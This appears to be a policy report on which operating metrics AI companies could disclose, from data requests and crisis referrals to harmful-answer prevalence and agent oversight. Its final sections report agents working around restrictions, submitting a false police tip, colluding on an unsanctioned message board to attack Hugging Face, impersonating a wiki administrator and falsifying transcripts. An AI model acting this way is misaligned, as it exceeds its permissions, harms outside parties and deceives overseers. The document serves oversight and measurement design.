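Counts of government requests for user data are easier to interpret because each request is a formal demand from outside the company, which does not have to detect anything. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for information such as account details, 146 for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests. The total was 794, up from 309 in the previous six months.

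Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 is a good model for counts of this kind because readers can see how many people the requests for data affected and how often the company complied. Anthropic received 20 requests for account information, covering 55 accounts, and provided data in seven cases. It also received two requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and provided data both times. National security requests are the exception, because Anthropic reports them a year late and only as a range, which for 2024 was "0-99".

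### California's count of crisis referrals

A count required by a bill can change before the bill becomes law, as happened with California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's "social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline.

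The July 3, 2025 version of the bill would have required operators to report each year how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up suicide with a user, according to *Senate Third Reading*, by the legislative analyst Bennett (2025). It would also have required independent auditors to check that operators complied with the law. TechNet, an industry group, and other trade organisations objected that the reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose chatbots without reducing risk much.

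The enacted law dropped the two counts and the audits. From July 2027, operators must instead report how many times they showed a crisis referral in the previous calendar year, along with their protocols. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

Referrals are much easier to count than suicidal thoughts. The operator's software shows a specific message and can record each time it does so, whereas people may disagree about whether a user who writes "I can't do this any more" is referring to suicide. An auditor could check the total against the software's records without reading any private conversations. The operator also doesn't have to publish a judgement about anyone's mental health.

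However, the number of referrals depends heavily on how each chatbot works. For example, users might express suicidal thoughts in 10,000 conversations a year with each of three operators' chatbots.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal conversations it detects | 9,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Referrals in each of those conversations | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Referrals shown to other users by mistake | 1,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
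| Figure it reports | 10,000 | 3,000 | 77,000 |

Operator B fails 7,000 people and reports the fewest referrals, which a reader could easily take as a sign that its users are doing well. Operator C protects the same number of people as Operator A but reports almost eight times as many referrals.

The July version would not have solved this problem, since it counted only the suicidal thoughts that the operator had detected, and Operator B would still have reported about 3,000. The greater loss was the count of how often the chatbot brought up suicide, the only figure that measured the chatbot's own behaviour. That count would have needed a better definition, though. A chatbot that gently asks a distressed user about suicidal thoughts may be doing the right thing, but it would have been counted the same as one that suggested suicide to someone who had not mentioned it.

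The enacted law also makes the count harder to interpret than necessary. Reports may include "only the information listed", so an operator cannot add its number of users or conversations. The law does not say whether to count referrals worldwide or only those to people in California. It requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but does not define them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out. It lets people sue if a violation injures them but sets no specific penalty for a missing or inaccurate report.

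Operators may also have to analyse and store sensitive conversations to meet the law's safety duties, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers a privacy risk. But they already need to detect suicidal users to refer them to help, so counting the referrals adds little to that risk. Reporting the number of users and conversations as well would add almost none. With those two numbers, officials could at least notice if one operator reports far fewer referrals per user than its competitors, and ask why.

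### The counts most worth requiring

Counts of use are the best figures to require first, because nearly every useful rate has one of them as its denominator and outsiders can't reconstruct them. A count such as "2 billion messages" does not measure harm by itself.

| Count | What it makes possible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Active accounts each month, by product | Bans or crisis referrals per account | One person may have several accounts |
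| Replies each month, by product and model version | Rates of harmful or wrong answers, and comparisons between versions | Automated features can inflate the total |
| Conversations on a few sensitive topics, such as health and suicide | Rates among the people most at risk | Requires a classifier and fixed categories |
| Answers that use web pages, links shown and links clicked | The share of answers that send readers to a source | Some clicks are hard to track |
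| Bans by reason, and appeals filed, decided and upheld | Separating changes in the rules from other causes | Detailed reasons could help people evade detection |

Companies may object that usage figures are trade secrets. A competitor could learn which products are growing fastest, and a company with disappointing numbers might lose customers or investors. This concern is reasonable for detailed or daily figures but less convincing for half-yearly totals, especially from companies that already publish their EU user numbers or report their revenue to investors. Rounding to two significant figures would hide small changes from competitors and alter each total by less than 5%, leaving it accurate enough to calculate most rates.

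The number of conversations on each topic is the most valuable of these counts and the hardest to standardise. A regulator could start with three or four categories, publish examples of conversations that belong in each, and let companies estimate the totals from a random sample. A company that changes the classifier it uses to sort conversations should run the old one alongside the new one for at least one reporting period.

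## Rates of harmful and wrong answers in real use

Prevalence, a measure that comes from social networks, is the share of all exchanges, or of all users in a period, in which a defined harmful event occurs. It shows how much harm still reached people after the company acted, which a count of actions such as bans or crisis referrals cannot show.

### From views to answers

Facebook explained prevalence publicly in May 2018, when it released its first enforcement data. Schultz (2018), the company's head of analytics, wrote in *Hard Questions* that the harm a bad post does depends on how many people see it and how badly each viewing affects them. Facebook could count views, but Schultz conceded that it had no numerical way to compare the harm of terrorist propaganda with that of child abuse images, so it looked at each type of violation separately.

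To estimate prevalence, a company draws a random sample of views, and reviewers decide how many showed content that broke the rules. Because the sample is of views instead of posts, a post that a million people saw is a million times as likely to enter it as one that a single person saw. Facebook (2019) compared this method to testing the air for pollutants. The figure includes posts that nobody reported, that were waiting for review or that a moderator wrongly left up. In the third quarter of 2020, 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views included hate speech, according to Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020).

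YouTube followed in April 2021 with its "violative view rate". Dave (2021) reported for Reuters that about 0.16% of views were of videos that broke YouTube's rules, about the same as a year earlier. Yet YouTube had removed nearly 171,000 channels for hate speech in the last quarter of 2020, roughly three times as many as in the quarter before, according to BusinessWorld's *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time*. YouTube attributed the jump to better detection. Someone who saw only the removals might have thought hate speech was spreading rapidly.

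Facebook also published a "proactive rate", the percentage of removed hate speech that its software had found before any user reported it. By 2021 this was over 97%. The rate leaves out hate speech that was never removed, so a company that found 97 posts itself, removed three more after complaints and missed another 10,000 would also have a rate of 97%. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and called prevalence its most important metric.

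For a chatbot, a plain random sample of answers is enough, because each answer normally has one reader. Defining a violation is harder. Facebook's rates for nudity, violence and hate speech added up to at least 15 million of every billion views, more than nine times YouTube's total. But each company measured violations of its own rules, so the figures don't show that Facebook was nine times worse. YouTube's rate also leaves out comments and, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, spam. Rates for ChatGPT and Claude would be just as hard to compare unless a regulator wrote the definitions.

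The platforms also assessed their own performance. Google hired a statistician, Barnett, to review YouTube's method. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, called it "thoroughly sensible" after reading company documents, interviewing Google's data scientists and analysing summary data. This is a useful check on the statistics, but a much weaker check on whether reviewers labelled the videos correctly.

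### Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal

In their 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that AI companies report on harmful answers in a similar way. For each category of harm, a company would disclose:

- how it defines the harm and detects it
- how often people encountered it during the reporting period
- how it enforces its terms of service, if the harm violates them, and how well this works
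- which protections it uses, such as filters, and how well they work

The categories would cover people who use AI to hurt others, for example by making deepfakes, as well as people who trust wrong advice or receive harmful content they didn't request. The photo app Lensa generated nude images from selfies that women had uploaded to get an avatar. Enforcement counts miss most of these harms, because someone who believes a wrong answer about divorce law hasn't broken a rule and wouldn't be banned.

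Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the reports are affordable because a small sample is enough. Their argument holds up well for common harms. In the earlier example, 4% of conversations about medicine doses contained a dangerous recommendation. A random sample of 10,000 such conversations would include about 400 with dangerous recommendations, enough to estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value. A pharmacist who spent five minutes on each conversation would need about 830 hours. But for a harm that occurs in one reply out of 20,000, the same precision requires a sample of 8 million replies. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 67,000 hours, or a year's work for 37 people.

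For such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that software pick out conversations likely to be relevant and that people judge them. A classifier can find conversations about medicine, but an expert has to decide whether the advice was wrong. They point out that if software could do the whole job, companies could use it to prevent the harm. This argument is weaker than it was in 2023, because a slow, expensive model may now be able to check a sample of answers well even if running it on every live answer would cost too much. Pinterest already uses AI to help label samples of views and calculates prevalence every day.

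They also expected companies to use their existing moderators, but conceded that medical, legal and financial answers would require experts. The moderators may also lack the time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

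OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, is the fullest disclosure of this kind so far. OpenAI estimated how often users showed signs of distress and how much ChatGPT's answers had improved after the company updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts.

| | Possible psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
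|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in substandard answers in live use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Test score before the update | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Test score after the update | 92% | 91% | 97% |

Of about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Some people fall into more than one category. The two suicide figures can't be combined to calculate how many such messages a typical user in crisis sends, because the share of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

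The first two rows describe ChatGPT's users, not its behaviour. A rise in the share of suicidal users could mean that more people are in crisis, or that people in crisis are turning to ChatGPT because it helped them before.

OpenAI did not publish how often ChatGPT's answers in these conversations fail to fully comply with its guidelines. It published only the relative fall in that rate. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. In a billion messages, about 500,000 would show signs of suicidal thoughts. At a rate of 7%, 35,000 of the answers to those messages would not fully comply, compared with 1,750 at 0.35%.

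Without a failure rate for real use, at least one news outlet seems to have used a test result instead. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines "9% of the time". This figure apparently comes from the 91% score on OpenAI's test. But OpenAI had chosen the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. The test also covered all the behaviour OpenAI wanted, not only referrals. The failure rate in real use could be far below 9%, but outsiders can't tell.

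The size of an improvement can differ between tests and real use. Substandard answers about psychosis fell by 89% on the test, from 73% to 8%, but by 65% in live use. On the suicide test they fell by 61%, close to the drop in live use. A regulator could not have predicted either live result from the test alone.

Human judgement adds more uncertainty. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers for OpenAI, and pairs of experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If a company reports that 2% of answers were bad one year and 1% the next, the reviewers may just have become more lenient. Meta's *Prevalence* describes a partial remedy, in which two people may label an item and a third settles any disagreement. A company could also publish two rates, one for answers that every reviewer considered bad and one for answers that at least one did.

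OpenAI called its figures an initial analysis and warned that later ones might not be comparable. It does not seem to have repeated the analysis, so the figures are not yet an operating metric. The company has since published other kinds of data, and its Signals series focuses on who uses ChatGPT and for what. In October 2026 it released its first report on teenagers, who spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Fewer than 2% used it for over three hours at a stretch.

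On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT's teen version, using more than a dozen accounts. The nonprofit found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that parental controls can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked long enough for the controls to become active and still produced no timely alerts. OpenAI could help resolve the dispute by publishing what share of such conversations on accounts with active controls led to an alert within an hour.

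Anthropic has published detailed test scores but no equivalent set of rates from real use. In December 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer conversations. It ran these tests without the product's system prompt, so neither score describes what Claude.ai users receive. Anthropic has also published one figure from real use: Claude resists users' requests in less than 10% of coaching or counselling conversations. This doesn't show how often it should have resisted.

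### How a good classifier can exaggerate a rare harm

A classifier's mistakes matter much more when the event is rare. In the example below, 150 of 100,000 users, or 0.15%, show signs of suicidal planning. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, so it detects 135 of them. The columns differ only in specificity, the share of harmless cases that the classifier correctly does not flag.

| | Specificity of 99.9% | Specificity of 99% |
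|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 135 | 135 |
| Other users flagged by mistake | 100 | 999 |
| Share of all users flagged | 0.23% | 1.1% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 57% | 12% |

With a specificity of 99%, the classifier wrongly flags about 1 in every 100 harmless users, which is enough to make the problem look more than seven times as common as it is. These false positives also make changes hard to detect. If the true rate doubled to 0.3%, the flagged share would rise only from 1.13% to 1.27%.

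A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them. Let *p* be the true rate, *f* the flagged rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The flagged rate is the sum of the true cases caught and the false alarms:

*f* = *s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists also use for medical screening tests:

*p* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

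For the second column, this is (0.01134 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1), which comes to 0.0015, or 0.15%.

Small errors in the specificity change the corrected rate a lot. If the company believed the specificity was 99% but it was really 99.1%, the formula would give a rate of about 0.04%, and if it was really 98.9%, the formula would give 0.26%. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 cases that the company already knows are harmless.

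OpenAI discussed this problem in a footnote and compared it to testing for a rare disease. It said it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it did not publish its error rates or say whether it had corrected for them. If the 0.15% is an uncorrected share of flagged users and the classifier catches 90% of true cases, the true rate would be 0.17% (about 1.3 million people a week) with perfect specificity and 0.06% (about 450,000) with 99.9% specificity. Developers that publish such a rate should therefore also publish the classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

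The error rates also have to use the same unit as the published rate, whether that is messages or users. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 0.5% of harmless users who send 50 messages in a week. That is over three times the rate OpenAI reported for suicidal planning.

A company can avoid measuring specificity by having people check a sample of the flagged cases. This gives the classifier's precision, the share of flags that are correct. Meta's *Precision* describes a similar measure for Facebook and Instagram, based on samples of content Meta has acted against. The true rate is the flagged rate multiplied by precision and divided by sensitivity, or 1.13% × 12% / 90% = 0.15% in the example. Checking 2,000 flagged users would put the true rate between about 0.13% and 0.17%, if the sensitivity figure is right. This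 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a fairly small sample can be enough.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among everyone else. In the example, the classifier misses 15 people among nearly 99,000 it does not flag, so reviewers who checked 10,000 of those would expect to find one or two. Reviewers can find more by sampling more heavily where cases are likely, as Meta does for some types of violation. For a chatbot, they could sample more of the conversations that the classifier came close to flagging.

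Sometimes a company will still find too few cases to estimate a rate. Meta then publishes only an upper limit. In one of its examples, terrorist propaganda accounts for no more than 4 in 10,000 views. A disclosure rule should let chatbot developers do the same. If reviewers find no harmful answers in a random sample of 10,000, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%, which is more honest than reporting zero.

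### Rates that still need a definition

The other rates that companies might report lack a common definition. The Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* summarises a workshop on measuring harm from chatbots, attended by researchers, policymakers, health experts and industry representatives, and recommends clearer categories of harm and more standardised measurement. Participants also stressed the difference between a harmful outcome and the mechanism that leads to it. A company's logs mostly record mechanisms, such as a chatbot encouraging someone to stop taking medication, but can rarely show whether the person did so and became ill.

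The definitions below are ones a regulator could start from.

| Rate | What would count as a case | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | An answer contradicts a named reference source as it stood that day | Answers to questions the source covers |
| Needless refusal | The chatbot declines a request that the company's rules allow | All requests the rules allow |
| Flattery | The chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user objects without new evidence | Correct answers that users dispute |
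| Getting past safeguards | The chatbot gives a prohibited answer to someone who tried to evade its protections | Attempts to evade them |
| Bias | One of the rates above differs between languages or groups | The same as for that rate |

Factual errors are easiest to define for narrow subjects with an official source, such as medicine doses or election dates. A general error rate would depend heavily on whether errors are counted per answer or per claim. If an answer makes 20 claims and one is false, the error rate is 100% per answer and 5% per claim. Many questions have no official answer, so a rate that covered only questions with one would leave out much of what people ask.

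Needless refusals are fairly easy to define because the company's own rules already set out which requests the chatbot should answer. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects related to suicide and self-harm, such as research on prevention. But a company with very strict rules would have few needless refusals by this definition, since it would count most of its refusals as justified. The definition also has to cover partial refusals and the switches to a weaker model that Anthropic's filters trigger. A company could reduce the rate to zero by having the chatbot answer everything, so the rate is only meaningful alongside a rate of harmful answers.

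There is less agreement on flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Anthropic defines it as telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true or would help them. Whether an answer would help someone is often debatable, and two of Anthropic's tests gave very different impressions of the same model. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than an earlier model that the company already considered good. But when it had to continue real conversations in which older models might have been sycophantic, it corrected course only 10% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, and Anthropic says users can find its pushback excessive. The definition in the table avoids this difficulty by covering only disputes about facts, but it excludes the flattery that probably does the most harm, such as agreeing with someone's delusions.

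Attempts to get past safeguards are easy to define, but their total number is hard to measure. A company notices many failed attempts because its filters stop them, while successful ones look like ordinary conversations. The company could partly solve this by running an improved classifier on a sample of older conversations and counting the attempts that the previous classifier missed. Detailed results should probably go only to a regulator.

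Bias is measured by comparing rates of harmful or wrong answers between groups of users, so its definition depends on how those rates are defined. Comparing languages is feasible because the text shows which language was used, but the classifier that detects harmful answers has to work equally well in each. If 2% of answers are harmful in both English and Polish, and the classifier catches 90% of them in English but 45% in Polish, harmful answers will seem half as common in Polish. False alarms would distort the comparison further. People may also ask different questions in different languages, so a company should compare answers on the same topics.

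Comparing groups of users is much harder, because the company usually doesn't know a user's ethnicity or religion and would have to guess from the conversation. Guessing would be intrusive and often wrong. A regulator would do better to test for bias between groups with invented users whose details it controls.

### Counting without reading private chats

Facebook's prevalence figures do not include private messages on Messenger or Instagram, so measuring a rate for chatbots would intrude more on users' privacy than measuring those figures does. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, and some might stop if they believed strangers could read their conversations.

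A company can calculate rates without any person reading the conversations. Anthropic uses a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, in which Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one. The tool counts the answers to questions with fixed options, such as yes or no. For open-ended questions, it groups similar answers, and Claude writes a description of each group. The tool drops groups that contain too few people or conversations. Staff who use it for research see the descriptions and totals but not the conversations.

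In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design studies with this tool. Each team wrote its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic could remove material for a few reasons, such as privacy, and it altered or withheld less than 5% of the results in each study.

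Specialists at Imperial College London tested the privacy protections by spending two weeks trying to identify users from the results, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). They identified no users, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

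The accuracy of the results is a bigger problem. Because nobody reads the conversations, mistakes are hard to notice. Claude also tends to find a problem when asked for one. If researchers ask it to criticise every conversation without letting it answer "no issues", it will criticise the good ones too. Anthropic says that results from open-ended questions cannot support strong claims about how common a harm is, and it recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. In an earlier check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the group the tool had put them in, but that check covered only topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

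Someone therefore has to read at least some conversations to measure the error rates. Anthropic had the outside teams try their questions first on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's real traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude. Asking users to volunteer their conversations has a similar drawback, since the people who agree may not be typical. A few people, bound by confidentiality, will probably have to read a small random sample of real conversations.

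Critics of disclosure rules can reasonably object that even automated reading is a form of surveillance. Companies already scan conversations, but this answers the objection only for harms they already look for. To measure a new category such as emotional dependence, a company might have to build a classifier that labels people in a way it hadn't before. A rule could limit the risk by requiring companies to run such classifiers on only a sample of conversations, keep the totals and delete the individual labels.

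Privacy protections can also make rare harms harder to measure. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a harm that occurs in one conversation out of 20,000 would appear about 12 times. A tool that drops groups of fewer than 20 people would omit this harm, and splitting the results by language would make the counts even smaller. Companies can use much larger samples for common languages, but for less common ones they may have to combine several reporting periods or give the figures only to a regulator.

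## Figures on AI agents and on use inside the companies

Rates per answer or per user are much less suited to AI agents than to chatbots. Most of what can go wrong with a chatbot is in the text that a person reads. An agent is a language model that operates software to carry out a task. It runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result, chooses the next step and repeats, sometimes for hours. A person may write one request at the start and read one message at the end, so the conversation could look harmless even if the agent altered another company's records in between.

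Figures built around conversations also leave out internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own model before or without public release. Models at this stage have no customers, so they don't appear in any count of users, and they may be the most capable the company has. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not captured. A rate of harmful chatbot answers would not have included these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, began monitoring whole runs of work and then restored limited access.

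### Unauthorised actions per task

The most useful event to count is an unauthorised action, in which an agent enters or changes something its task did not permit it to touch. This is easy to judge when an agent breaks into another company's server, but instructions are often vague. Someone who asks an agent to "get the website working again" hasn't said whether it may delete old backups. A regulator could start by counting only cases in which an agent used access that nobody had given it, or carried on after a restriction had blocked it. That would miss the deleted backups, but two reviewers would usually agree on what to count.

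Developers should count deception separately from other failures. Researchers at Anthropic list altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript among the failures specific enough to measure.

The denominator matters even more for agents than for chatbots. Suppose that in one month a company's agents carry out 2 million tasks, made up of 400 million actions. They take 2,000 unauthorised actions, spread over 400 tasks. Of the 2 million tasks, 50,000 last more than an hour, and these longer tasks include 300 of the 400 with unauthorised actions.

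| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions per million actions | 2,000 ÷ 400 million | 5 |
| Unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks | 2,000 ÷ 2 million | 1 |
| Tasks with an unauthorised action, per 1,000 tasks | 400 ÷ 2 million | 0.2 |
| The same, for tasks of more than an hour | 300 ÷ 50,000 | 6 |

One agent that tries the same forbidden step 50 times raises the first two figures as much as 50 agents that each try it once. Repeated attempts by one agent do not inflate the third figure. The fourth shows that long tasks are 30 times as risky as the average task.

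Anthropic has published some figures of this kind. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, the company's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found that the model got around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorisation in under 0.0002%. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task can require hundreds. If every task took 500 completions and each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of a violation, about 5% of tasks would contain one. The real share could be far lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and violations probably cluster in a few tasks. If Anthropic also published the rate per task, readers would know the real share.

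### The share of internal activity that is monitored

A company could report the share of all AI agent actions on its own systems that a monitor checked, where a monitor is a person or program that can raise an alert. The total would include actions taken in tests and training.

A single percentage for all of a company's models could hide the most important gap in its monitoring. If the company's agents take 100 million actions in a month and it monitors 99 million, it can report 99%, even if the other million were everything its newest and most capable model did. Companies should therefore report the share for each model, and separate the actions they checked live from those they checked later, when it was too late to stop them. Even then, the share doesn't measure how good the monitor is.

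Gathering such figures from several companies seems feasible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents they use internally. The assessment covered the same month at all four companies. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California summaries of their risk assessments on internal use, and including the monitored share would let officials track it from one summary to the next.

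### What ARI and METR would have companies disclose

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants federal officials to track how far companies have automated AI research. In August it published a blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). In October it followed with a framework that would give the federal government more insight into AI's role in developing new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

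The August blueprint is modeled on how US listed companies report to investors. Developers would file figures every quarter and report any material change in research automation within four business days of discovering it. The rules would cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The filings would be confidential, but companies would publish summaries of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish a combined report each year.

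METR's proposals are broader and less specific. In a preliminary note of June 2025, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, METR argued that developers should share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, even if they never release those models. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises the options for sharing this information, which include disclosure to government, to outside researchers or through a trusted intermediary. In a submission on US AI policy, METR also recommended measuring how far the leading developers have automated their research and how much they rely on AI.

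| Measure | Proposed by | Is it an operating metric? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power devoted to autonomous work, by type of research | ARI | Yes |
| Share of autonomous outputs that a person examined | ARI | Yes |
| Work done by AI, in equivalent hours of a researcher's time | ARI, only as a supplement | Yes, but the company estimates it |
| Whether human review meets a set test of meaningful oversight | ARI | No, it is a judgement |
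| Degree of research automation and reliance on AI | METR | Yes, once somebody defines it |
| Training runs and deployments above a set size | METR, if circumstances warrant | A regular count would be |
| Training methods and capabilities of internal models | METR | Mostly not |

The share of outputs that a person examined is probably the best figure on the list. Suppose agents propose 10,000 code changes a week and staff examine 2,000 of them, or 20%. If the agents' output grows to 50,000 and staff still examine 2,000, the share falls to 4% without anyone deciding to reduce oversight. However, a company could raise the share by having staff approve each change after ten seconds. ARI's test of meaningful oversight partly addresses this, because it covers whether the volume and speed of the work leave a supervisor able to assess it properly. The company could also insert known errors into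 the work and report how many its reviewers catch.

The share of computing power is easier to audit, since companies keep records of what runs on their machines, but it could be very misleading. An agent might use very little computing power to design an experiment that then takes thousands of chips a week to run. Even when AI designs every experiment, the autonomous share could be below 1% if the company attributes only the design to the agent, or close to 100% if it attributes the experiment too. ARI would leave such measurement rules to the regulator.

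METR acknowledges that disclosure could leak competitive information and encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. The confidential filings that ARI proposes would reduce the first problem. To address the second, ARI proposes that no company be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. This helps, but a worrying filing could still lead to an examination or stricter reporting duties, so companies would keep some reason not to investigate risks thoroughly.

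### Time to detection

Several events in 2026 suggest other figures worth requiring. METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, some of them on US government sites. The report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes the impact as minimal. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) that the police called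 the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The time to detection shows that an agent could contact the police without anyone at the company noticing for weeks. A count of harmful outcomes would have made this look trivial, since the tip misled nobody. The time to detection should run from the action until staff or software first identified it. A second figure should run from then until the company told whoever was affected. The two months cover both periods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from failing to notice the action and how much from being slow to report it.

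Disclosure to the public can take longer still. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board. The agents were impersonating one of the site's administrators by May 26. The public learned of the incident only in early September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for months.

Searching old records can make a company's median time to detection look worse. Suppose a company detects nine incidents within a day, then finds 11 more that are two months old when it reviews its records. Its median rises from under a day to two months, even though a regulator would want the company to do such a review. Companies should therefore report incidents found by routine monitoring separately from those found in later reviews, and state how much material each review covered.

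Anthropic's reviews also show how much the incident rate depends on that last number. After OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It later scanned 481 million transcripts and found four cases of models reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is a rate of about one in 120 million, but all four cases occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. If all four were among the 141,000 runs, the rate for those runs was about one in 35,000, and it would be higher still for the runs that had an internet connection by mistake.

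### Agents acting outside their task

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why it helps to count agents as well as incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An incident report would count this as one event, but it involved hundreds of times as many agents as a case like the false police tip, in which one agent acted alone.

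Coordination also changes the kind of danger. In each case that Anthropic disclosed in July, one Claude instance worked alone and never tried to hide what it had done. A count of incidents would give each of those cases the same weight as the attack on Hugging Face.

A useful figure would be the share of agents that acted outside their task in a given period. The investigation's headline figures include the number that did so, but not the total number that ran. If OpenAI was running 2,000 agents on this kind of test, a third of them joined the attack, but if it was running 100,000, fewer than 1% did. A simpler figure would be the number of messages between agents that the company meant to keep apart. This should always be zero, so any other value is a warning. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents in July exchanged more than 70,000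 messages.

A quarterly report would have come too late to stop the attack, because the activity the investigators examined lasted only from July 7 to July 13 (Greenblatt, 2026). But if the company had computed the figure hourly for its own use, the figure could have triggered an alarm, and the quarterly report would then show how often these alarms occurred.

The count of violations should come from network and server records that the agents can't alter. According to noze, agents had falsified 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined. A company that counted violations from the agents' transcripts would miss some, probably including the worst.

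Most of these incidents occurred in tests, which don't normally produce operating metrics, but the agents reached real websites and companies. It seems sensible to require a separate count of tests that affected outside systems, without including ordinary test scores.

### Time to halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This figure describes what the system can do, but it would become an operating metric if OpenAI timed every real halt and drill and regularly published the median and longest times.

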